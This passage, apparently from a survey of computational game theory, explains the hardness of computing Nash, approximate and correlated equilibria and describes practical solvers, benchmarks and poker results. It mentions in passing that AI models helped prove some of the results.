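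If the test instead fails in every round, more than 0.5% of the weight is always on clearly inferior pairs. The filter removes only 0.25%, so it never removes the best pair. A player who submitted the list of best pairs would therefore keep their full weight and earn 1. In the actual game, the players' lists are random draws, so the scores fluctuate by an amount proportional to 1/√C. With enough players, switching to this list still earns more than 0.95 on average. The average regret is then above 0.9, which cannot happen in a 0.9-equilibrium, so the test must succeed in some round.

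The number of players depends on δ and ε but not on the number of actions in G, so the payoff table has polynomial size, but the polynomial is enormous. If G has ten actions per player, each player in this example has 100<sup>1,197</sup> possible lists. The theorem also does not establish how many players make a given ε hard. For ε = 0.9, the number must be more than ten, since the one-player-at-a-time method already guarantees 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 for ten players.

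The same construction works if we require only a small fixed fraction of the players to have regrets of at most ε. It also bears on a conjecture, published with the thresholds, that a polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee 1/2 in graphical games with any number of actions per player. Under PPAD-ETH the conjecture is false, because a game with C players is a graphical game in which everyone is connected to everyone else.

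The reduction itself needs no hypothesis. If polynomial-time algorithms could guarantee a regret of at most 0.99 for every fixed number of players, then polynomial-time algorithms could also guarantee 0.01, or any other fixed regret above zero.

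## The case for approximate equilibria as the target

Exact equilibria are hard to compute, and so are approximate ones when the error has to be small. Difficulty alone doesn't determine which we should aim for, since we may still need to solve the harder problem. The usual case for approximation has four premises: an exact equilibrium may have no finite decimal form, low regret is easy to check, payoffs are usually estimates, and players may ignore tiny gains. All four hold in many games, but they don't all support the same kind of approximation.

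### Writing down an exact equilibrium

The only equilibrium of Orzech and Rinard's three-player game includes the irrational probability (√13 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.303, so a solver that returns decimals can only approximate it.

A polynomial can describe a number like this exactly, but the degree required can grow very quickly. The lowest-degree polynomial with integer coefficients that has √2 + √3 as a root is x⁴ − 10x² + 1. Adding √5 raises the degree to 8, and the square root of each further prime doubles it, so the sum of the square roots of the first thirty primes has degree 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion. Three-player games of modest size can have equilibrium probabilities proportional to sums like this. We could write the sum itself on one line, but even comparing it with a whole number is an instance of SQRT-SUM.

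A player can play an exact equilibrium even if its probabilities are irrational. To use an action with probability p, the player tosses a fair coin to produce binary digits, compares them with the digits of p, and stops at the first difference, using the action if the coin's digit is smaller. This takes two tosses on average, so the player rarely needs more than a few digits of p. But those digits must come from an exact equilibrium, and computing them is the near-exact problem.

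The first premise therefore shows that a solver must return less than a full exact answer, but it gives no reason to prefer low regret to nearness to an exact equilibrium. Yannakakis points out that when solutions are irrational, we have to specify which information about them we want, because different tasks can have different complexity. The premise does not apply to two-player games, which always have an equilibrium whose probabilities can be written as short fractions.

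### Checking a profile

A player's regret is the highest expected payoff among their actions minus the average expected payoff, weighted by the player's own probabilities. Suppose a solver returns (0.57, 0.59, 0.30) for Orzech and Rinard's game, giving the probabilities that players 1, 2 and 3 choose action 0. Player 1 expects 0.59 × 0.70 = 0.413 from action 0 and 1 − 0.59 = 0.41 from action 1. Player 1 chooses action 1, the worse action, with probability 0.43, so their regret is 0.43 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0013.

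| Player | Payoff from action 0 | Payoff from action 1 | Probability of the worse action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4130 | 0.4100 | 0.43 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 0.3010 | 0.3000 | 0.41 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.6726 | 0.6637 | 0.70 | 0.0062 |

Player 3's payoffs run from 0 to 2, so we halve the last figure to put it on the usual scale. The profile is a 0.0032-equilibrium. With three players and ten actions each, the same check reads each of the 3,000 payoffs once, and running it doesn't require trusting the solver.

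No comparable check exists for whether a profile is near an exact equilibrium, and a short certificate of nearness would place SQRT-SUM in NP. We know this profile lies within 0.0043 of the exact equilibrium only because we have a formula for that equilibrium.

The error ε is easy to measure, but that does not make it the right measure. In a magazine version of their paper, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) compare an ε-equilibrium to a number r that almost solves a polynomial equation, so that |f(r)| ≤ ε. Such a number may be far from any root. If f(x) = x<sup>20</sup>, then f(0.5) is below one in a million, yet the only root is 0. This hardly matters for polynomials, because efficient algorithms find the roots. We have no such algorithm for equilibria, so we often have to choose between verifying that a point is an ε-equilibrium and trusting that it is close to an exact one.

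Regret measures how much a player could gain by deviating, which is exactly the gain that the definition of equilibrium rules out. Whether we care about that gain depends on the use.

### Estimated payoffs

Economists estimate payoffs from data, and AI researchers often estimate them by simulating a game many times. Suppose every entry in the measured table is within δ of the true one. An expected payoff is a weighted average of entries, so it too is within δ of its true value. Let x be an exact equilibrium of the measured game, and let x′ be the same profile after one player has deviated. Write u for that player's true expected payoff and û for the measured one. Then

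u(x′) ≤ û(x′) + δ ≤ û(x) + δ ≤ u(x) + 2δ.

The middle step holds because x is an equilibrium of the measured game. The player can therefore gain at most 2δ by deviating in the true game, so x is a 2δ-equilibrium of that game. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) contains this bound for any number of players.

The bound cannot be improved. Suppose two actions are truly worth 0.51 and 0.49, but we measure both as 0.50, so δ = 0.01. A player can then always use the second action in an equilibrium of the measured game, but doing so has a regret of 0.02, or 2δ, in the true game.

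If x is only a γ-equilibrium of the measured game, its regret in the true game is at most 2δ + γ, by the same argument. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) also shows that every exact equilibrium of the true game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the measured one, and that every 2δ-equilibrium of the measured game has a regret of at most 4δ in the true game. An analyst who solves the measured game exactly may therefore miss all the true equilibria, which are only guaranteed to be among its 2δ-equilibria.

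Accurate measurements are expensive. For payoffs between 0 and 1, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) gives a number of samples per cell that is enough to bring all N entries of the table within δ of the truth, except with probability q:

m ≥ ln(2N/q) / (2δ²).

A two-player game with ten actions each has 200 payoffs in 100 cells. For δ = 0.01 and q = 0.05, the formula requires about 45,000 simulations of each cell, or 4.5 million in all. An exact equilibrium of the resulting table has a true regret of up to 0.02, compared with up to 0.021 for a 0.001-equilibrium. Reducing δ to 0.001 would take 450 million simulations. Once the solver's error is small relative to the sampling error, making the solver more accurate therefore barely lowers the bound on true regret.

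This premise does not apply when the rules of a game fix the payoffs, as in poker, and it does not justify a regret far above the measurement error. Where it does apply, it is an even stronger argument against targeting nearness to an exact equilibrium than against targeting exactness. If the two actions worth 0.51 and 0.49 have measurement errors slightly above 0.01, the worse action can appear better. An exact equilibrium of the measured game is then as far as possible from the true equilibrium, although its regret in the true game is only 0.02.

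### Ignoring small gains

Daskalakis and colleagues describe an approximate equilibrium as one with "low incentive to deviate". Finding a better strategy takes effort, and a player who could gain only a little may not bother.

Whether a gain is small depends on the stakes. If payoffs that range over ten million dollars are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a regret of 0.001 is worth ten thousand dollars. An advertiser who loses a hundredth of a cent in each of a million auctions a day loses a hundred dollars a day. A single extreme outcome can also distort the scale. Suppose a game normally pays between 0 and 100, but one cell of the payoff table is a crash with a payoff of minus one million. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, a regret of 0.0001 is as large as the whole ordinary range.

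We can wait to choose ε until we have worked out how much a player could gain by deviating and how hard that deviation is to find. This approach is sound, but a smaller ε makes the computation harder.

A more serious objection is that an approximate equilibrium can predict quite different behaviour from an exact one. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. In the version that Daskalakis and colleagues give, both players get 0 if they cooperate and −4 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets −5. Suppose two players repeat this game 100 times and count their average payoff. In every exact equilibrium, they defect in all 100 rounds. Suppose instead that each cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. The best deviation is to defect in the last round, when the other player can no longer punish it. That gains 1 in one round out of 100,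 or 0.01 on average, so the regret is less than 0.0017 of the 6-unit payoff range.

Constant cooperation and constant defection are therefore both 0.0017-equilibria. Cooperation may well be the better guess about how people would behave, but an analyst who accepts every profile with regret this small has no basis for choosing between them.

In this game, any ε below 0.0016 would exclude the cooperative profile. Etessami and Yannakakis discuss theorems by Anderson showing that a point that is almost fixed by a function is near an actual fixed point, if the accuracy is high enough. For one class of smooth functions, the required accuracy is proportional to the desired distance. But the theorems apply to each function separately, so they do not limit how the constant of proportionality varies from game to game. In the games built from repeated squaring, a profile with doubly exponentially small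 regret can still be at distance almost 1 from the only equilibrium.

The best guarantee known for polynomial-time algorithms is also coarse, allowing each player in a two-player game a regret of about 0.31. Suppose that the goalkeeper in the penalty kick dives right three times in four and the kicker picks a side with a fair coin. The kicker scores half the time but could score three times in four by always shooting left, so the kicker's regret is 0.25. The goalkeeper, who gets 1 for a save on the left and 2/3 for one on the right, earns 0.375 but could earn 0.5 by always diving left, so the goalkeeper's regret is 0.125. Both regrets are well within the guarantee, even though the kicker is playing poorly.

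Daskalakis and colleagues wrote in 2009 that a polynomial-time algorithm for every fixed ε would greatly ease the negative implications of their result. Rubinstein's theorem has since made such an algorithm unlikely. But a guarantee concerns the worst-case game, and we can measure how good a particular answer is by computing its regret. If a solver returns a profile with regret 0.001, it has found a 0.001-equilibrium, whatever its guarantee. The fourth premise therefore depends on how solvers perform in practice.

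### Low regret or the equilibrium itself

Low regret is enough when the question is whether anyone has a reason to deviate. For example, a regulator can compute each firm's regret from complying with proposed rules. Low regret is also enough when advising players in a two-player zero-sum game. If a pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium, each player's strategy guarantees a payoff within 2ε of the best that can be guaranteed, however far the pair is from an exact equilibrium. In other games the advice is less robust, because a player's regret is small only as long as the others play their recommended strategies.

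Some uses require the equilibrium itself. *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) mentions estimating a model's parameters and comparing its predictions with experiments. Suppose we see a kicker shoot left with probability q and want to infer v, the value that goalkeepers attach to a save on the right when a save on the left is worth 1. In an exact equilibrium, the goalkeeper is indifferent between diving left and right, so q = v(1 − q), and an observed q of 0.40 gives v = 2/3. But if the goalkeeper dives left half the time and we assume only that the players are in a 0.05-equilibrium, a true v of 2/3 is compatible with any q from 0.34 to 0.46. The same formula would then give estimates of v from 0.52 to 0.85.

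In other problems the function is only a device for defining a number, and points that it almost fixes have no meaning of their own. Etessami and Yannakakis give the example of branching processes, which model the growth of populations. Suppose that each individual leaves two offspring or none, with equal probability. The probability x that its line eventually dies out satisfies

x = 1/2 + x²/2,

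and the only solution is x = 1. At x = 0.9 the right-hand side is 0.905, so the function moves the point by only 0.005. Someone who accepted 0.9 would conclude that a line has a one in ten chance of surviving for ever, when in fact it is certain to die out.

### Hardness as a criticism of equilibrium

The choice of target also depends on which equilibria players can find. *The Tractability of Market Equilibria* (2009) quotes a much-repeated remark by the computer scientist Kamal Jain as "If your laptop can't find it, neither can the market." Daskalakis (2017) includes a version of it in his lecture slides under the heading "Universality requires tractability". Much of the appeal of Nash's theorem is that it covers every finite game, but an equilibrium that players cannot find in a reasonable time is a doubtful prediction of what they will do. Papadimitriou told Communications of the ACM that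 the hardness results undermine the use of Nash equilibrium as a prediction of "what will happen in a game". According to Roughgarden, this type of criticism goes back at least to the computer scientist Michael Rabin.

Many economists are unconvinced. A commentary printed with *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibrium* (Communications of the ACM, 2009) reports the argument that a game designed to defeat an algorithm is unlikely to arise naturally. It notes that researchers have found fast algorithms for random games and many restricted classes of games, and that the simplex algorithm works well in practice even though it takes exponential time in the worst case.

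Roughgarden accepts much of this but wants defenders of equilibrium to say which structure makes their games easy to solve and to prove that it does. He trusts results about random games less because, under the usual definitions, a random game belongs to any of the well-studied structured classes with probability zero.

Players can reach an approximate equilibrium quickly in some congestion games but not in others. In a congestion game, players choose resources such as roads, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. Suppose that players switch only when they can cut their costs by some fixed percentage. Roughgarden cites a proof by Chien and Sinclair that such players reach an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time if everyone has the same options and costs do not jump too sharply. Skopalik and Vöcking proved that if the options differ, players can need exponentially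 many switches.

Another reply is that markets may be able to reach an equilibrium that a laptop cannot compute. *The Complexity of Coordination* models equilibrium as the result of many simple agents interacting in parallel. In its simulations, agents on a scale-free network, where a few agents have very many connections, settle down within a reasonable time. The paper concludes that computational complexity does not diminish the empirical relevance of Nash equilibrium.

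Roughgarden answers arguments of this kind in general terms. If a computer can efficiently simulate one person's decisions, it can also efficiently simulate a polynomial number of people who interact a polynomial number of times. A market can be faster than one machine because its participants work in parallel, but only by a factor of about the number of participants, which is small compared with an exponential. The network simulations are consistent with this answer because they ran on a computer. They show that some games are easy for both agents and computers, which is also consistent with Jain's remark.

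Players who adjust their strategies over time may not reach even an approximate equilibrium. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* reports a proof that no method of adapting to previous play reaches one efficiently in every game. INET Oxford's *When does one of the central ideas in economics work* describes research in which players of complicated games with conflicting incentives rarely settled on stable strategies and instead kept changing them, usually chaotically.

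An equilibrium prediction can still be right for a particular game despite the hardness results, but, as Quanta Magazine puts it, economists have to justify what is special about that game. The criticism is weaker when equilibria are used to advise players, because an adviser can use far more computing time than the players would. It is also weaker for approximate equilibria with a moderate ε, which can be computed in quasi-polynomial rather than exponential time in two-player games.

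### Correlated equilibrium as a rival target

Another response is to give up independent randomisation and aim for a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody can gain by disobeying if the others obey. With two players, let μ<sub>ij</sub> be the probability that the mediator recommends row i and column j. The row player's conditions are

Σ<sub>j</sub> μ<sub>ij</sub>(A<sub>ij</sub> − A<sub>kj</sub>) ≥ 0 for every recommended row i and alternative row k,

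and the column player's are similar.

The game of chicken shows what a mediator can add. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, they get 0. If one drives on, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −5. If both drive on, they get −10 each. A mediator could tell both to swerve with probability 5/7, only the first to drive on with probability 1/7, and only the second to drive on with probability 1/7.

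A driver told by the mediator to drive on knows that the other will swerve, so obeying is the better choice. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will also swerve with probability 5/6. Swerving then earns −5/6 on average, and driving on earns 5/6 − 10/6 = −5/6, so disobeying gains nothing. The drivers' payoffs sum to −8/7 ≈ −1.14 on average, compared with about −1.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium and −4 in each of the two equilibria where one driver always swerves.

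The conditions are linear in the unknown μ<sub>ij</sub>, so a linear program finds an exact correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. For two players with ten actions each, the program has 100 unknowns and 180 obedience conditions. The polynomial running time holds for any number of players, so neither PPAD-hardness nor FIXP-hardness arises. A linear program can also find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, whereas finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. According to Roughgarden, Gilboa and Zemel were the first to give such results as a reason to prefer correlated equilibrium. He adds that simple learning rules lead to correlated equilibria quickly, even when players know only their own payoffs.

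Correlated equilibrium gives a weaker prediction than Nash equilibrium, since a game usually has many more correlated equilibria. In a one-off encounter such as a penalty kick, there may also be no mediator or shared signal to correlate the players' choices.

Many-player games with short descriptions are harder because the linear program has one unknown for each of exponentially many cells, but Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a polynomial-time method called "ellipsoid against hope". It requires that each player has only polynomially many actions and that we can efficiently compute expected payoffs when players randomise independently.

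The second requirement often fails. If a strategy consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, a player has 2<sup>100</sup> actions, but these are the corners of a cube that can be described with only 200 inequalities. In a polytope game, each player chooses a point in a flat-sided region such as this cube, and the payoffs are linear in each player's own point. In October 2026, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* proved that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium of a polytope game is PPAD-complete, so in these games it is as hard as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium.

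The proof begins with an imitation game like Rubinstein's, in which one player picks a point x to match the other's point y, and the other picks y to match f(x) for a Brouwer function f. Each player loses the square of the distance to their target, so the best response to uncertainty is to pick the average of the possible targets. In a correlated equilibrium, every recommended x is therefore an average of recommended points y, and every recommended y is an average of values of f at recommended points x. The recommended points x thus form a "fixed set", a finite set in which every member is an average of values of f on the set.

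A fixed point is a fixed set with one member, but larger fixed sets can be far from any fixed point. For example, a quarter-turn of a disc has fixed sets of four points near the rim. The proof therefore slows the function down so that it moves each point x only a small fraction α of the way to f(x). Each step in a cycle of k points then has length at most about α, so the points are close together. Because f does not change abruptly, it moves them all in nearly the same direction. These movements must sum to zero around the cycle, so each is almost zero and every point is almost a fixed point. To handle fixed sets that are not cycles, the proof runs copies of f side by side at several values of α and uses the fact that one pattern of averaging must work for all of them. Finally, it replaces the squared distances with linear payoffs and extra constraints.

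The theorem applies when the error is small and the algorithm must list the profiles that the mediator may recommend, using at most N<sup>C</sup> entries, where N is the size of the game and C is any constant. The paper proves hardness outright for exponentially small errors. For errors of N<sup>−c</sup>, where the constant c depends on C, its proof assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI's model has proved. These conditions are necessary to some extent, because applying f repeatedly from any starting point yields an approximate fixed set with error ε and only about 1/ε points. For games with sequential moves, learning algorithms find an approximate correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for every fixed ε. Under PPAD-ETH, no algorithm does that for Nash equilibria, so correlated equilibria remain easier to compute when a moderate error is acceptable.

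Correlated equilibrium has another advantage over Nash equilibrium when the answer has to be exact. In *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) study sequential games in which players remember their own past moves and what they knew, and a mediator recommends a complete plan to each player before play begins. They used GPT-6.2 Astra to help derive their results, and proved that finding an exact correlated equilibrium of this kind is in PPAD for any number of players. With two players, the problem is PPAD-complete if the list of profiles must stay within certain limits that grow quadratically with the size of the game. By contrast, finding an exact Nash equilibrium of such games is FIXP-complete.

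Their algorithm uses an approximate Nash equilibrium as a stepping stone:

1. Find an ε-equilibrium for an extremely small ε that still has a short binary description, which is a problem in PPAD.
2. Treat the players' independent strategies as a mediator's distribution, and reduce it to a short list of profiles without changing what anyone could gain by disobeying.
3. Solve a linear program for new probabilities on the same profiles.

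The gains from disobeying are linear in these probabilities. If ε is small enough, the linear program therefore removes the remaining error, as it does for Nash equilibria of two-player games. With three or more players, the same low regret is enough to reach an exact correlated equilibrium, though it might leave us far from every exact Nash equilibrium.

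## What equilibrium solvers do in practice

Hardness results describe the worst game of each size, but a solver only has to handle the games that people give it. Practical methods can therefore take exponential time in the worst case and still be useful, provided most of those games are easier. *Equilibrium computation*, the documentation page for the Gambit package's solvers, lists eleven methods, three of which work only for two-player games. The table shows the main ones.

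| Method | Players | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | two, constant-sum | one equilibrium |
| Lemke–Howson | two | every equilibrium that its paths can reach |
| Corner enumeration | two | every equilibrium at a corner of the solution set |
| Support enumeration | any number | all the equilibria it can find |
| Global Newton method | any number | equilibria to within a tolerance |
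| Quantal response path | any number | one equilibrium to within a tolerance |
| Simplicial subdivision | any number | equilibria to within a tolerance |
| Descent from random starts | any number | equilibria to within a tolerance, or nothing |

### Methods for two players

With rational payoffs, the Lemke–Howson algorithm can compute equilibrium probabilities as exact fractions. Gambit's tutorial *Stripped-down poker* solves a one-card game with a closely related method. In the equilibrium, Alice always bets with a king and bets with a queen one time in three, and Bob calls two times in three.

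Support enumeration solves a linear program for each guess at the supports. *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* (Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, 2005) made this much faster by trying supports of equal size before unequal ones, and small ones before large ones. It also skips any support containing an action that is always worse than another against the opponent's chosen support. In the penalty kick, if the goalkeeper only dives left, shooting left earns 0 and shooting right earns 1. No equilibrium can then have the kicker shooting left, so the search skips every kicker support that includes that action.

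Integer programming uses a general-purpose optimiser to search for the actions each player may use. Each action gets a variable that is either 0 or 1. If it is 1, the action must be a best response, and if it is 0, the action's probability must be zero. For two players, all the other conditions are linear. The optimiser can also look for a particular equilibrium, such as one with the highest total payoff.

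### Methods for three or more players

With three or more players, each guess at the supports leads to polynomial equations. To solve them, Gambit's support search divides the space of strategies into cells until each contains either one equilibrium or none. It stops dividing at a minimum cell size and limits the number of cells per support, so it can miss equilibria in difficult cases.

Path-following methods start from a game with an obvious equilibrium. The global Newton method of Govindan and Wilson adds a large bonus to one action of each player, so that each player uses that action. It then tracks the equilibrium as the bonuses change, until they reach zero and the game is the original one again.

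Quantal response changes the players' behaviour instead of the payoffs. Each player uses an action with probability proportional to e<sup>λu</sup>, where u is the action's expected payoff and λ measures how precisely the player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the players come closer to playing best responses. In the game of A and B, the symmetric solution satisfies

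p/(1 − p) = e<sup>λ(1 − 2p²)</sup>,

which gives p = 0.5 at λ = 0, about 0.58 at λ = 1, 0.68 at λ = 10 and 0.704 at λ = 100. The limit is the exact equilibrium, 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

Simplicial subdivision is the Sperner walk on a grid of strategy profiles. Gambit starts with a coarse grid and uses each result as the starting point on a finer one, until the largest regret is small enough. Gambit's descent method minimises a function that is zero only at equilibria, but it can get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium.

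### Learning from repeated play

In regret-minimising methods, the players play the game against each other many times. For each action, a player keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the player actually earned. In the next round, the player chooses each action that has a positive total with probability proportional to that total. Totals of 3, 1 and −2, for example, give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) does this at every decision point of a game with sequential moves.

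In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, but in other games they may not. Suppose the two friends choosing a restaurant both go to the Italian one in even rounds and both to the Thai one in odd rounds. Each earns 3/4 on average. If one of them had instead made the best fixed choice, always going to their own favourite, that friend would have earned only 1/2. Each friend's average strategy is to choose each restaurant with probability 1/2. If they both do this independently, each expects 3/8 but could get 1/2 by always choosing their favourite, so the averaged profile has a regret of 1/8.

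In general, learning guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over the cells of the payoff table from which no player gains by committing to one action in advance. *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent* (2025) tested several methods on 100 games from each class in GAMUT, a standard library of game generators. Most of the strategies found by regret matching were not close to a Nash equilibrium, and no method was best on every class.

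### Tests on standard games

Porter and colleagues compared their support search with Lemke–Howson on two-player games with 300 actions each. They generated 100 games from each of more than twenty GAMUT families and stopped any run that reached 30 minutes. The support search had the lower median time on every family. On games with independent, uniformly random payoffs, it solved every instance up to 1,000 actions, while Lemke–Howson solved none with more than 600.

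In games with six players and five actions each, which have 93,750 payoffs, a many-player version of the search again had the lowest median running times, ahead of simplicial subdivision and the global Newton method.

Much of this success was due to the choice of games. Many had a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, and the search looks for those first. Even Lemke–Howson found equilibria that used at most ten of the 300 actions per player on average. Games were difficult when one player's payoff tended to be high where the other's was low. Neither method solved any game when the correlation between the payoffs was −0.9.

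Fearnley, Igwe and Savani (2015), in *An empirical study of finding approximate equilibria in bimatrix games*, added families that generally have no pure equilibrium. In a ranking game, for instance, each player pays for some level of effort, and the higher score wins a prize. With a limit of 15 minutes, exact methods failed on most of the harder games with 1,000 actions per player. The polynomial-time approximation algorithms coped with 2,000, and their average regrets were often far below their guarantees:

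| | Three-step method | Zero-sum start | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed regret | 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.3393 |
| Uniformly random games | 0.35 | 0.03 (56 s) | 0.00 (229 s) |
| Correlation −0.9 | 0.32 | 0.00 (55 s) | 0.00 (529 s) |
| Ranking games | 0.32 | 0.15 (7 s) | 0.00 (207 s) |

The three-step method took less than a hundredth of a second on these games, but its regret was not much better than its guarantee. Descent was the most accurate method and usually the slowest. This high-precision version ran out of time on 17% of the games. Its regret was often 0.01 or less, and at worst 0.14, in a game where two players distribute soldiers over several hills.

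Fearnley and colleagues then searched for bad cases with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters games and keeps those with the highest regret. It found a game with only five actions per player on which descent has a regret of 0.3385, almost exactly the guarantee. A refined version of the zero-sum method had a regret of 0.024 on the same game, so running several algorithms and keeping the best answer is an easy precaution. This can still give a poor result, since the search also found a game on which the best of three algorithms had a regret of 0.3189.

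Games that are hard for an exact algorithm can be very easy to solve approximately. Savani and von Stengel built games on which Lemke–Howson takes exponentially long, and these games contain a few very large payoffs. When payoffs are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, nearly all the others are close to zero. The rescaled game with 30 actions per player has a pure strategy profile with regret below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

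### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, found the same weakness in GAMUT's multiplayer games. In four of the five families they examined, checking every pure strategy profile gave a good answer within two seconds. They therefore used the fifth family, in which players interact over a network, and generated 96 games with up to six players.

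Their method multiplies each action's probability by its shortfall from the best response and minimises the largest of these products. By Nash's theorem the minimum is zero, and every profile that attains it is an equilibrium. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. An ordinary optimiser finds a profile where the largest product is small.
2. The algorithm splits the space of profiles into regions and uses linear approximations to calculate a lower bound on the objective in each.
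3. It discards every region whose bound is above the best value found so far, and splits the others again.

If we stop early, the regret is at most the current value times the largest number of actions any player has. With a limit of one hour per game, this method solved all 96 games. An integer program solved 19, and another recent complete method (one that always finds an equilibrium given enough time) solved 20. Much larger games remain intractable because the payoff table becomes too big.

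The best method can also change during a run. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Solver at the Right Time*, trained a controller that switches between iterative methods based on their progress. In one game with five actions per player, a method began to oscillate, and switching to another after 20 payoff evaluations cut the average error over the run by 69%. On new games with three to five actions per player, the controller and a learned starting point together reduced the average error by 27% to 44% compared with a single fixed method. These games are small enough for exact methods, so the experiment is evidence about how iterative methods behave more than a practical advance.

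Benchmarks closer to real applications often avoid the general Nash problem. *GUARD* (2025) builds security games from settings such as protecting elephants in a national park in Cameroon. It includes Nash solvers for zero-sum games, but for other games it computes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first.

### Why random games are easy

Suppose we draw every payoff independently from a continuous distribution in a two-player game in which each player has n actions. A given row is the best response to a given column with probability 1/n, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Each of the n² cells is therefore a pure equilibrium with probability 1/n², so the game has one pure equilibrium on average. For large n, the number of pure equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

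Bárány, Vempala and Vetta found that random games with normally or uniformly distributed payoffs have an equilibrium in which each player uses only two actions, except with probability of order 1/log n. Searching for such an equilibrium is usually fast but can still be slow on average, because when the search fails we have to fall back on a method such as Lemke–Howson, whose best known time bound is about 2.598<sup>n</sup>. Multiplying that bound by a failure probability of 1/log n still gives an exponential bound on the average time.

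*Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) overcomes this problem for games in which each payoff is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its algorithm looks for a pure equilibrium, then for one with supports of a chosen size, and runs Lemke–Howson only if both searches fail. The paper shows that this failure is exponentially unlikely for nearly all values of p.

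The simplest case is when p is fairly large. Any cell where both players get 1 is an equilibrium. With n = 100 and p = 0.1, each of the 10,000 cells has a 0.01 probability of being one, so the chance that there are none is 0.99<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. Even if Lemke–Howson needed about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> steps when there are none, this would add less than one step to the average.

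For smaller p, the algorithm looks for cycles in a graph that has an arrow from a row to a column if that cell pays the column player 1, and from a column to a row if it pays the row player 1. It needs a cycle through ℓ rows and ℓ columns with no other arrows between them, where no outside action receives arrows from more than one member of the cycle. If both players mix evenly over their actions in such a cycle, each of those actions earns 1/ℓ and no outside action earns more, so the profile is an equilibrium. The proof shows that random games contain so many possible cycles that at least one of this kind almost always exists. Two narrow ranges of p, near 1/n and 1/√n, remain open.

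Finding an equilibrium of a win-lose game is PPAD-complete in the worst case, but the two results are compatible because the games produced by the PPAD reduction can be too rare to raise the average running time much. With 100 actions per player there are 2<sup>20,000</sup> win-lose games, all equally likely when p = 1/2. Even if an algorithm needed 2<sup>100</sup> steps on 2<sup>19,000</sup> of them, those games would add only 2<sup>−900</sup> steps to its average.

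### Poker

The largest successes have come in two-player zero-sum games. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports that CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, "essentially" solved two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors, and compression reduced the memory it needed from 262 to 10.9 tebibytes.

A perfect opponent would gain an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against the resulting strategy, or about one big blind every thousand hands. Because the game is zero-sum, the strategy loses no more than this on average, however the opponent plays.

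CFR need not converge to an equilibrium in games with more than two players. Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, used a form of CFR and beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Its winnings are good evidence that it plays well against people, but they do not measure its regret.

Researchers can compute very accurate equilibria for much smaller three-player poker games. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) solves three-player Kuhn poker, in which each player receives one card and there is one round of betting. No player could gain more than 1.4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> by deviating, which is about the limit of precision in ordinary computer arithmetic.

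Leduc poker is a little larger and has two rounds of betting. In *When Are We Near Nash?*, Li and Huang (2026) used recent variants of CFR to reduce regret in a three-player version to about 10<sup>−6</sup>, compared with 10<sup>−3</sup> for an earlier learned method. They also tested 64 two-player versions in which tied players recover only part of their bets, so the games are not zero-sum. The best of their sixteen methods reached a regret of 10<sup>−5</sup> in 80% of these games, and at least one of the sixteen did so in 89%. Learning can therefore work well outside zero-sum games, even though no theorem guarantees it.

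### Reporting the regret

Gambit's accuracy setting, maxregret, is a fraction of the payoff range and defaults to 10<sup>−8</sup>. In the game of A and B, whose payoffs run from −1 to 1, any profile that Gambit returns as an equilibrium therefore has a regret of at most 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. The global Newton and quantal response methods meet any tolerance given enough time, but descent may never meet it from a given starting point.

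A reported regret also depends on which profile the researchers chose. Li and Huang point out that a recent benchmark reported the lowest regret at any checkpoint of a run. The final profile's regret can be ten times higher, and finding the best checkpoint requires an exact regret calculation at each one. They propose selecting the profile by an upper bound on its regret, which takes almost no extra computation because the learning method already keeps the totals it needs.

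For two players, the bound comes from an exact identity. A player's regret in the averaged profile is the sum of two differences:

- what the best fixed action would have earned over the rounds, minus what the player did earn;
- what the player did earn, minus the expected payoff of the averaged profile.

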